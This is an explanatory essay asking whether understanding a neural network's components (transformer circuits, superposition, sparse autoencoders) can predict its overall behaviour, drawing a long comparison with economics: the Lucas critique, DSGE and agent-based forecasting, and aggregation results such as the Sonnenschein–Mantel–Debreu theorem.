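# Can understanding neurons and circuits predict what a whole neural network will do?

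## What it would mean to predict a network from its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. A neural network is a large numerical function whose settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and their developers can look up every weight and still be unable to say how the model arrives at an answer. Researchers in the field hope that understanding the parts will let people predict what the whole network does, including in situations where nobody has tried it. They disagree about how far that can go, partly because "parts" and "predict" can each mean several things.

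### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most work on language models concerns transformers, the design nearly all of them use. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a paragraph, a program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

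Inside the network each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after L layers as a running sum:

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and the running total is called the "residual stream". Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) both write to it. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a "query" at the current position and compares it with a "key" at each earlier one. Where the match is strong, it copies across a third quantity, the "value". MLPs work on one position at a time, and each contains many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, adds a constant,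 and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to get a single number, σ(w·h + b). The MLP then adds a fixed pattern to the stream for each neuron, scaled by that neuron's number.

The parts' contributions add together, which should help in predicting the whole, but each contribution depends on the total so far. Changing an early head therefore changes the inputs to all the later parts.

### A circuit small enough to draw

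Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and a person could trace them. One test task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

The model did this with two neurons in its first MLP layer and one attention head in a later layer. The first neuron outputs a positive number at any opening quotation mark. The second outputs a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. The head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the sign of the second neuron's output, which shifts the prediction toward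 the matching closing mark.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. "Double or single" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers its parts produce on a given input). Researchers also use "feature" for the internal direction itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to a confusion between what a representation is about and what carries it. A component is any part that someone treats as a unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a head, a feature or something larger. The two neurons and the head form a circuit, a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. At the finest level of detail, the string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

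Researchers usually test whether a circuit is responsible for a behavior by ablation, which means switching off a component, or replacing its output, to see what changes. Gao and colleagues froze components at their average value over the training data. The model could still do a task when everything outside the task's circuit was frozen, but its performance dropped sharply when only the circuit was frozen. By this measure, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary, at least for those tasks.

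That is evidence of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model computes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A lookup table of the right closing mark for every test string would match the model's outputs without explaining how the model produces them. Gao and colleagues concede that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

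Gao and colleagues needed circuits roughly 16 times larger to account for the same tasks in a normally trained network than in a sparse one that predicted code equally well. One suspected reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. For example, a model might have only two neurons to hold three features (quote type, bracket depth, and whether the line is a comment). It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither neuron stands for a single feature. If two features occur together, each reads at half strength, so the scheme works well only when features seldom coincide.

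The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features. Researchers have used it to recover millions of features from large models. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal role, and that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The sparse models avoid some superposition, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability. The quotation-mark circuit comes from one of these specially trained models, so it may not be typical of circuits in ordinary ones.

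### Running the model is already a perfect prediction

Researchers have better access to a neural network than natural scientists have to almost anything they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can intervene at any point, yet do not understand the system. In one sense, they can already predict its output perfectly by running it on the prompt with any random draw fixed, but this is no help as a forecast.

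So we should ask more narrowly whether an explanation built from components lets anyone learn something without running the model, or about cases nobody has run. The unrun cases matter more because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets a person reconstruct or extend them. A complete printout of the weights is too long to meet this standard.

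A second circuit from Gao and colleagues is a full example of prediction from parts, though in a small model on a toy task. The model had to decide whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This mechanism lets us predict two errors. A stray open bracket in a comment before the list should raise the average and make the model close the list twice. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it only once. Both errors occurred in the full model, and dilution also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

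### Five things to predict

"Predict" covers at least five jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

The most modest goal is to predict the next token on one prompt. Researchers trace which features fed into which others on that input to produce a graph for that single prediction. Since running the model already gives the token, the graph is useful for explaining why the model chose it. According to Barez and colleagues, most current circuit-finding methods work at this scale, and behaviour over many generated tokens remains hard to summarise.

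Average performance on a task is measured over a whole set of prompts. To predict it, researchers look for a small circuit that reproduces the model's score on that set, as Gao and colleagues did with 20 hand-made coding tasks. However, a circuit can match the model's average score while getting different prompts wrong.

Predicting a network could also mean predicting its behaviour out of distribution, on inputs or in conditions unlike those used to test the model or the explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, so whether the explanation still holds is always an open question on a new distribution. Gao and colleagues found that some parts of their string-closing circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data and others did not.

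Rare failures are a separate problem because random testing usually misses them. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a million will pass a test of a thousand random prompts 99.9% of the time, and its average score will barely change. Knowledge of a network's components could in principle rule out such failures, which testing cannot do. Sharkey and colleagues discuss "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a network's components and showing that none of them could support, for instance, instructions for a bioweapon. But this requires a complete list, which is much harder to produce than a good account of typical behaviour.

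The last thing to predict is the effect of further training. Training changes the weights, so running the current model cannot show, even in principle, what it will do afterward. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning (a shorter round of extra training for a particular purpose) mostly strengthens circuits that already exist. If that held generally, a model's current circuits would give some indication of how it will behave after more training. Which abilities a new training run will produce is a much more open question.

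### Weak and strong emergence

People who doubt that the parts will explain the whole often call a network's behaviour emergent. Loosely, an emergent property is a property of the whole that no part has alone. That is too cheap to settle anything, since, as Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, remarks, file cabinets and decks of cards have such properties too. (Machine-learning researchers also call an ability emergent when it appears as models grow, which is a separate usage.)

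Philosophers distinguish two more demanding senses of emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent, in Chalmers's terms, if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) found this idea "uncomfortably like magic" and proposed a milder one. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules governing the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step.

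Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. The only rules are that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino throws off debris for 1,103 steps and then settles down. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to learn this was to run it. There can be no general shortcut for telling whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle, because one can build a universal computer inside the game, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computer program halts.

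Only weak emergence is at issue for a neural network. The weights, the input and the rules of arithmetic fix the output, so there is nothing left for a strongly emergent property to determine. If the program picks tokens at random, the random draws count as one more outside condition, following Bedau's treatment of chance. Chalmers's one clear candidate for strong emergence is consciousness, but whether a machine is conscious has no bearing on which token a deterministic program returns. He lists connectionist networks, an older name for neural networks, among the standard examples of emergence that can be deduced from lower-level facts, "perhaps with great difficulty".

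Chalmers and Bedau disagree about what weak emergence is. Chalmers treats it as partly psychological, so high-level facts count as emergent when they are interesting and hard for an observer to deduce. Bedau defines it formally, as behaviour that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate. Better interpretability tools could therefore remove a network's emergence in Chalmers's sense but not in Bedau's. Whether a given network behaviour meets Bedau's condition is a further question, close to what computer scientists discuss as computational irreducibility.

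Bedau extends weak emergence from single states to laws, meaning regularities that hold across many starting conditions and that nobody can derive without simulating many of them. "This model refuses dangerous requests" is a claim of that sort, and it matters more than any single output. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the need to simulate is not enough, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible. On that view, a behaviour can be impossible to derive from the parts without simulation and still have a short description at its own level.

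### Explaining an output and forecasting one

A forecast of what a model will do is made before the answer is known and can turn out wrong, whereas an explanation of past behavior starts from a known answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe the usual work as tracing a success back to the mechanism that produced it. They worked in the other direction on five tasks, including one in which a model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They took the internal variables that carry the correct solution on familiar prompts, altered the prompts (replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, for example) and used those variables to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Their best method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% on a standard score for ranking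 right answers above wrong ones. This is good evidence that causal knowledge carries over to unfamiliar inputs, but it is not quite forecasting in the strict sense, because the method runs the model on each new prompt and inspects its internals before making a prediction.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, come closer. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing marks and the other requiring proper nesting. The models all did nearly perfectly on familiar strings but differed from one another on strings where the rules disagree. The researchers could predict which rule a model would follow on those strings from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. But when they ablated the attention heads whose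 patterns predicted the nesting rule, they found that some of those heads had been suppressing it.

So a forecast can succeed even when the obvious causal explanation is false. A faithful account of a circuit can also fail to forecast, since it may hold on one set of inputs but not on another. Relying on symptoms is harder for someone worried about one particular large model, who usually cannot check them against hundreds of comparable models as Li and colleagues could.

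### Why economics is a useful comparison

Economists have had a version of this problem for much longer. They know the main kinds of parts in an economy, chiefly households and firms, and can study them one at a time, but the economy as a whole still surprises them. They have argued for decades about whether its behaviour follows from the parts in any usable way. Williams and colleagues list economics among the fields that explain things by mechanisms, and Chalmers expects economic facts to be deducible in principle from lower-level ones. Neither remark goes as far as a detailed parallel between economies and neural networks, which differ in important respects. But economists' work on the question has produced theorems about when totals follow regular laws, as well as a long record of forecasts to check, and interpretability research is too young to have much of either.

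## The case in economics for starting from individuals

A model of the whole economy has microfoundations if economists have derived it from the choices of individual households and firms. Many economists began to insist on microfoundations in the 1970s, after models fitted directly to economy-wide statistics had failed badly. They accepted that one can forecast an economy a few quarters ahead without knowing much about the people in it, but they thought one had to start from individuals to predict the effects of a new policy.

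### Models fitted to economy-wide statistics

By the 1960s, American economists had built large statistical models out of equations for consumption, investment, wages and so on, each linking a few totals. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes their general form as

y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices, employment), x covers things the government controls, such as tax rates, and ε is random shocks. θ is a list of numbers that describe how strongly each quantity responds to the others. Economists estimated θ from past data. To compare two policies, they simulated the economy with two paths for x and kept θ the same.

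Economists did use ideas about individuals to decide which variables belonged in which equation. But theorists worked on the equations one at a time, and Lucas complains that they let the behaviour of the whole be whatever resulted when someone put the equations together.

One of these equations was the Phillips curve, named after A. W. Phillips, who studied wages and unemployment in Britain in a 1958 paper. In the American models, lower unemployment went with higher inflation, and many economists read this as a trade-off that governments could exploit. *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (Lucas and Sargent, 1978) reports that the models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could hold unemployment at 4% by accepting inflation of 4% a year. Policy in the 1970s was inflationary on average, so according to the models the decade should have had the lowest unemployment since the 1940s.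 It instead had the highest since the 1930s, which Lucas and Sargent call "econometric failure on a grand scale".

### How expected inflation shifts the curve

A small example shows how a trade-off can be real in past data and still be useless as a guide to policy. Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation turns out as people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. (The numbers are made up, and Lucas's own version uses output instead of unemployment.)

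unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Lucas explains the effect of surprises by what sellers can see. A baker knows the price of bread but learns only later what has happened to prices in general. If bread sells for more than expected, the baker should bake more if people want more bread, but not if all prices have gone up. The baker cannot tell which has happened, assumes it is a bit of both, and bakes somewhat more. When the real cause is general inflation, sellers everywhere make the same mistake at once and total output rises.

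Now suppose the government has kept inflation near 2% for years and people have come to expect 2%. Actual inflation varies between 1% and 3%, so unemployment varies between 5.5% and 4.5%. An economist who plots the two finds a perfect line, unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and concludes that 4% inflation would bring unemployment down to 4%. If the government raises inflation to 4%, unemployment does fall to 4% at first. Once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment goes back to 5%, but inflation is still 4%.

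| Actual inflation | Unemployment when people expect 2% | Unemployment when people expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 3% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 4% | 4% | 5% |

The economist could not have foreseen this from the old data, because expected inflation never changed during those years and its effect was included in the constant, 6. Lucas points out that adding past inflation rates to the equation would not help in a case like this.

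The slope can also change, because sellers learn from experience how to interpret price surprises. Suppose half of the variance in these surprises has come from demand for particular goods. A baker who gets 2% more than expected for bread will then act as if bread had become 1% more expensive relative to other goods. If policy becomes erratic and the variance of the general price level triples, demand for particular goods accounts for only a quarter of the total, and the baker acts as if the relative price had risen by 0.5%. A government that tries to exploit the trade-off with erratic inflation therefore weakens it.

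In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that permanently higher inflation would not lower average unemployment. Economists tested the claim by simulating it on most of the major models, and Lucas reports that every result contradicted it. He thought these tests were irrelevant because the simulations left out the change in expectations on which the claim depended. The 1970s then went much as Friedman and Phelps would have expected. This is probably the best forecast that reasoning from individuals has produced in this field, and it came from a short argument about expectations, without a detailed model of any individual. But it is only one episode, and Keynesian economists, who had built most of the large models, replied that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s mostly had other causes, such as the rise in oil prices.

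### The Lucas critique

Lucas's general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that a change of policy changes θ. The numbers in θ summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect, and what they expect depends on how the government behaves. A simulation that holds θ fixed will therefore give the wrong answer, even if economists have estimated θ perfectly.

The error can be large. An investment tax credit lowers the cost of new equipment, and economists had estimated its effect as if firms assumed any credit was permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions will later withdraw it, so firms have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas considers a credit that is typically on for one year and off for five. Using the earlier researchers' interest and depreciation rates, he calculates that its effect on investment is about 4.5 times as large as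 their method implies.

Lucas had no quarrel with the models' short-term forecasts, which he thought were good and likely to get better. He put this down partly to forecasters not relying on their published equations. If a model had been running too high for several quarters, they lowered it by the average recent error. This follows a drifting θ well enough for a while, but it gives no clue to where θ will go under a new policy. Lucas and Sargent likewise describe ordinary forecasting as sophisticated extrapolation, for which nobody needs to understand the economics of the model. (Lucas was not writing about neural networks, but a similar worry applies to them, since a component may play a different role when conditions change.)

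Lucas also saw a limit to his own approach. He thought economists can hope to predict how people will respond to a rule they know and understand, but that no conceivable model could forecast the consequences of unannounced government decisions that follow no pattern.

### From tastes and technology to DSGE models

If θ changes with policy, economists need to find underlying factors that do not. The usual candidates are tastes, such as how much people value leisure or prefer spending now to spending later, and technology, meaning what firms can produce from given inputs. Economists often use the term "deep parameters" for the numbers that describe tastes and technology. The modeller specifies these parameters, assumes that people do the best they can for themselves, and works out how people would behave under each policy.

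Lucas and Sargent also assumed that markets clear, so prices adjust until supply matches demand, and that expectations are rational, which means that people make the best possible forecasts from the limited information they have. Under these assumptions, when the government changes its rule for the money supply, the modeller also has to change the equations for consumption and investment, in ways that follow from the theory.

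In 1978 this was mostly a promise. Lucas and Sargent admitted that nobody had yet built a model of this kind as detailed as the large Keynesian ones. They hoped to explain booms and recessions mainly by monetary surprises like the one that fools the baker, but *Robert Lucas and Real Business-Cycle Theory* (2022) recounts how that hope was disappointed. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott then took over the lead from Lucas, as De Vroey describes in *Lucas on the Lucasian Transformation of Macroeconomics* (2010). They kept the optimising individuals but explained booms and recessions by changes in productivity. Other economists later put back some Keynesian features, especially prices and wages that adjust slowly.

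Cahn, Feve and Matheron trace how this line of work led to the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models that central banks now use. The models are dynamic because the people in them plan ahead, and stochastic because random shocks keep hitting the economy. "General equilibrium" means that the modeller solves for all the markets together. Most DSGE models have a representative agent, a single imagined household whose choices stand for everyone's. This makes the mathematics far easier than tracking millions of different people who all have to forecast one another.

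The standard example is the model in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007). Its households choose how much to work and consume over an infinite future, and their satisfaction depends partly on habit. Firms set prices but can revise them only at random intervals, and a central bank sets the interest rate. Smets and Wouters estimated 36 parameters by fitting the model to seven series of US data, including output, inflation, wages and hours worked. Nearly half of those parameters, 17, describe random shocks that the theory takes as given rather than derives from anyone's choices.

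### Doubts about the foundations

Robert Solow, best known for his theory of economic growth, was sympathetic to microfoundations but objected to the kind economists were demanding. He saw no reason to assume that the real economy works like the textbook one, in which prices bring every market into balance. If it doesn't, a model built on that assumption has the wrong foundations. Solow also thought economists might be exaggerating the need for microfoundations, since the harder sciences do not always describe things down to the molecule. Lucas and Sargent could fairly answer that their complaint was about a specific failure, and that economists need some account of individuals to predict how people will respond to a new rule, though this does not show that they need one for every purpose.

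The deep parameters may not stay fixed. In the Smets–Wouters model, firms revise prices at random intervals, and the chance of a revision is constant. But a shop would surely change its prices more often at 20% inflation than at 2%, so the constant looks like the sort of number Lucas warned about. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, cite further evidence. When economists drop the assumption of rational expectations, some of the sluggishness they had attributed to fixed features of the economy turns out to come from how people form expectations. An estimate of how strong people's habits are, for instance, may partly reflect a wrong assumption about how well they forecast.

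The Lucas–Sargent method also faces a logical objection. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method is itself open to the Lucas critique. Roughly, people with rational expectations would already allow for the possibility that the government will change its rules, but a modeller who compares outcomes under two permanent rules leaves this out. The argument does not vindicate the older models, whose parameters θ were at least as likely to shift. Lucas and Sargent say that whether a model's parameters stay the same when policy changes is an empirical question, so deriving the model from tastes and technology cannot settle it in advance.

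Other critics deny that a representative agent counts as a microfoundation. Alan Kirman argued this using the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, which shows, roughly, that assuming each person chooses rationally restricts total demand very little.

### How well DSGE models forecast

Smets and Wouters tested their DSGE model on data from 1990 to 2004 that they had not used to fit it. They compared it with a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), a statistical model that predicts each series from recent values of all of them and contains almost no economic theory. They concluded that the DSGE model was "able to compete", whereas they had written "outperform" in an earlier paper on the US economy. The result impressed central banks because many economists had assumed that models built on optimising households were too stylised to forecast with.

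In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested the same model more strictly. They made 104 sets of forecasts from 1992 to 2004, each time refitting the model using only the figures available on that date. They compared the results with a BVAR and with the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare using their own judgment. The DSGE model had the smallest typical error for growth and, except at very short horizons, for inflation.

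But all three sets of forecasts were poor. Edge and Gürkaynak measured how much of the variation in actual inflation each set accounted for. The DSGE model's forecasts accounted for 13% in the current quarter and about zero in the next. The Greenbook's accounted for 48% in the current quarter but only 8% in the next. For GDP growth, the DSGE model's figure was below 10% at every horizon. Predicting the period's average every time would have been about as accurate as any of the three, and often more accurate, though nobody could have known that average in advance.

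Edge and Gürkaynak do not count this against the model. The economy was unusually calm in those years, and a central bank that controls inflation well removes the predictable part of it, just as a working thermostat leaves only the temperature changes caused by unforeseen draughts. On this view, even a correct model would fail to forecast inflation. They acknowledge that a wrong model would fail too, so the calm years provide little evidence about whether the microfoundations are any good.

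There was much more to forecast in 2008. Edge and Gürkaynak extended the comparison to 2010, using a survey of private forecasters in place of the Greenbook. None of the forecasts predicted the recession a year ahead. The private forecasts improved as each quarter drew nearer, because forecasters could see monthly figures and read the news, but the DSGE model's did not. The model had no financial sector and no lower limit on interest rates, and its interest rate forecasts went deeply negative. Edge and Gürkaynak warn that a test is not truly out of sample if it covers the period the model was built to explain. That seems right, and it also weakens the original 1990–2004 result.

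The BVAR may also have been a weak benchmark. In a later comparison using the same DSGE model, *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) found that simpler statistical models typically forecast better than the large BVAR, though no method was best overall.

### Simulating the individuals

These results might be due to the representative agent, which agent-based models do without. The modeller gives many separate agents simple rules of behaviour, lets them trade, and adds up what they do. Poledna and colleagues built a full-scale model of Austria, with about 8.9 million people, firms in 62 industries, a government and a banking sector. They took most of the parameters directly from the census and the national accounts. In each simulated quarter, the agents form expectations about growth and inflation, follow their rules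 of thumb and search the markets for trading partners. GDP is the total value of what they produce.

Poledna and colleagues started their simulation of Austria's entire population from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, averaged 500 runs for each, and forecast up to three years ahead. One benchmark was an AR(1), a very simple model that predicts a series from its last value using two estimated coefficients. For GDP, the errors of both the agent-based model and a DSGE model were within 9% of the AR(1)'s at every horizon, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agent-based model also matched the AR(1) on interest rates, where the DSGE model's errors were 2.5 to 3.1 times as large. The agent-based model may have done about as well as the AR(1) on GDP partly because its simulated people use AR(1) rules to form their expectations.

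The agent-based model's error for GDP three years ahead was 49% lower than that of a small vector autoregression, a less suitable statistical model. But if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. A decade holds only about three separate three-year periods, so the test could hardly have detected a real advantage. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), an earlier draft, claimed that the model could "significantly outperform" its rivals in the long run, but the published version claims only that it can compete with them. The test also used revised statistics, some of which appear four or five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

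In another exercise, Poledna and colleagues gave the models the actual path of Austria's exports and imports. The DSGE model then forecast GDP three years ahead 33% better than the simple benchmark, a significant difference, but did much worse on inflation and consumption. This exercise is closer to the conditional prediction that Lucas cared about, although the condition is a path for trade rather than a new policy.

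Newer work has not changed the picture much. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds a housing market, among other features, to the Austrian design, and describes agent-based forecasts so far as matching or beating standard models "in some cases". Economists have also built DSGE models whose households differ in wealth and income, called HANK (heterogeneous agent New Keynesian) models. Acharya, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating HANK for Central Banks*, tested a prominent one against the Smets–Wouters model and found it notably less accurate on real activity. Its consumption forecasts especially disappointed them, because more realistic households should have helped most there. Economists who compared a different HANK model with its exact single-household counterpart found nearly identical accuracy, so the added realism need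 not make forecasts worse, though it did not improve them much either.

Building from individuals has not clearly improved routine forecasts of growth or inflation. Microfounded models forecast about as well as simple statistical ones, and adding detail about the individuals has not reliably made them better. That may be good enough for the programme's supporters. Sargent (2025) recalls that Lucas held himself to preserving the quantitative successes of earlier modellers, Keynesians included. By that standard, a microfounded model needs only to match the old forecasts, as long as it also predicts the effects of new policies. Predictions about new policies are much harder to check. Testing them would require a series of cases in which a government changed its rules after modellers had published their predictions, and none of these researchers designed their tests around such changes.

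## Why individual behaviour does not fix aggregate behaviour

In a representative-agent model, an economist works out how one household would behave and then applies the same equations to national income and spending, without first showing that they hold for totals. Whether they do is an instance of the aggregation problem, the question of when a total or average is a lawful function of other totals or averages. Economists have exact answers to parts of this problem, but most are discouraging.

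### A tenant and a landlord

Suppose an economy consists of two households, a tenant who spends 90p of each extra pound of income and a landlord who spends 30p. If £100 moves from the landlord to the tenant, the landlord spends £30 less and the tenant £90 more, so total spending rises by £60. Total income has not changed, so no formula that calculates total spending from total income alone can be right both before and after the transfer.

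We can ask what households would have to be like for such a formula to exist. Let c_i(y_i) be what household i spends when its income is y_i. If only total income matters, then moving a pound from household i to household j must leave total spending alone, so j's extra spending has to equal i's cut:

slope of c_j at y_j = slope of c_i at y_i

If the formula is to work for every distribution of income, this must hold for every pair of incomes. Keep y_i where it is and let y_j vary. The right-hand side stays the same, so the slope of c_j cannot change with income either. Every household's spending is therefore a straight line, and all the lines have the same slope b:

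c_i = a_i + b·y_i, which gives C = (a_1 + a_2 + …) + b·Y

Households can still differ in a_i, the part of their spending that does not depend on income, but they must all respond to extra income in the same way.

William Gorman proved the general result for many goods in 1953: total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if consumers' Engel curves, which plot a household's demand for a good against its income, are all straight lines with a common slope (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015, *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*). The paper reports that studies of household data have found strong evidence against the representative consumer. It adds that those studies rely on estimated curves, and that a test using only actual purchases might be more favourable to the representative consumer, partly because it is a weaker test.

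Gorman's condition is so strict because it must hold for every distribution of income. If the tenant and the landlord always share extra income equally, total spending rises by 60p for each extra pound, and an economist could use that figure in forecasts for years. Those forecasts would fail if the government taxed the landlord to pay the tenant. This failure would differ from the one in the Lucas critique, because neither household would have changed its behaviour or expectations. But Per Krusell and Anthony Smith later found a model economy in which this problem hardly mattered.

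### When dearer bread sells better

Any change in prices, like a government transfer, makes some people richer and others poorer. In an invented economy, a baker owns 100 loaves and a dairy farmer owns 100 cheeses. The baker likes to eat two loaves with every cheese, and the farmer likes one loaf with every two cheeses. They sell what they own at the going price and buy what they want. A cheese costs £1 throughout.

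| Price of a loaf | Baker wants | Farmer wants | Total wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 50 loaves, 25 cheeses | 40 loaves, 80 cheeses | 90 loaves, 105 cheeses |
| £1 | 66⅔ loaves, 33⅓ cheeses | 33⅓ loaves, 66⅔ cheeses | 100 loaves, 100 cheeses |
| £2 | 80 loaves, 40 cheeses | 25 loaves, 50 cheeses | 105 loaves, 90 cheeses |

At £1 a loaf, everything sells. At £2, people want more bread than there is despite the higher price, because the rise has doubled the baker's income and the baker is the one who prefers bread. A shortage normally pushes a price up, so the price would rise further. Below £1 there is a surplus, which pushes the price further down. The price could stay at £1, but it would not return there after a disturbance.

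Together, the baker and the farmer also break a basic rule of consistent choice that each of them obeys individually. Under this rule, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, someone who picks one bundle when another is affordable should not later pick the other when the first is still affordable. When bread costs £2, the pair choose 105 loaves and 90 cheeses, although 100 of each would have cost the same £300. When bread costs £1, they choose 100 of each, although they could have had 105 loaves and 90 cheeses with £5 to spare.

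### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

Excess demand is what people want minus what there is. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, writes it for a whole economy as

F(p) = Σ_a [ f_a(p, p·e_a) − e_a ]

Here p is the list of prices, e_a is what person a owns at the start (the endowment), p·e_a is its value, and f_a is what that person would buy at those prices with that much money. In the bread example, F at £2 a loaf is +5 loaves and −10 cheeses. The economy is in equilibrium when F is zero for every good.

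Three properties of each person's excess demand carry over to the total:

- Continuity. Excess demand does not jump, so a small enough change in prices changes it only slightly.
- Homogeneity (of degree zero). If all prices double, nothing happens, because people get twice as much for what they sell and pay twice as much for what they buy.
- Walras's law. At any prices, the total value of excess demand is zero, because people spend exactly what their endowments are worth. At £2 a loaf, the missing bread is worth £10 and so is the unwanted cheese.

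In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein asked whether rational choice by individuals implies anything about total excess demand beyond the three properties. He, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that it implies almost nothing more. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) gives a precise version. For any function of prices that has the three properties, and any minimum price above zero, however small, there is a group of people whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above the minimum. The group needs no more people than there are goods, and they all have textbook preferences, meaning that they choose consistently, want more of every good, and prefer mixtures to extremes.

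With two goods, for instance, one could draw an excess demand curve for bread that crosses zero seven times, and some pair of perfectly rational people would produce it. Their combined demand can violate the Weak Axiom even though each person's choices satisfy it.

The minimum price is a real restriction. Yves Balasko objected that economists know something about demand for goods that are nearly free, and that this knowledge considerably narrows the class of possible functions. Kirman does not think the objection materially affects the point.

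### Making the individuals more alike

In Debreu's proof, each person always wants more of one particular good, whatever the other goods cost. It was natural to suspect that the theorem depended on people being strange or implausibly different from one another.

Mantel showed in 1976 that the result still holds if everyone's preferences are homothetic, meaning that at given prices a person buys goods in the same proportions at any income, as the baker and the farmer do. Kirman and Koch (1986), in *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*, proved that it also holds if everyone has the same preferences and owns goods in the same proportions but different amounts. The distribution of wealth can even be chosen in advance. Kirman later explained that only perfect equality is ruled out, so the people can be as close to identical as anyone likes.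 Differences in wealth are enough because people with the same preferences may still buy goods in different proportions when one is richer than another.

Some combinations of assumptions do restore order:

| Assumption about individuals | What follows for total excess demand |
|---|---|
| Rational choice only | Little beyond the three properties |
| Homothetic preferences | Little beyond the three properties |
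| Identical preferences, same basket in different amounts | Little beyond the three properties |
| Identical and homothetic preferences | Same as for one consumer |
| Homothetic preferences, fixed shares of total income | Same as for one consumer |

The last two rows describe special cases, and approximately meeting their conditions is not enough. Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, notes that identical homothetic preferences guarantee a single equilibrium, but finds economies with several equilibria when preferences are only nearly identical. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, also find that an agent who inherits the structure of a population's preferences exists only under strong restrictions on everyone's utility function.

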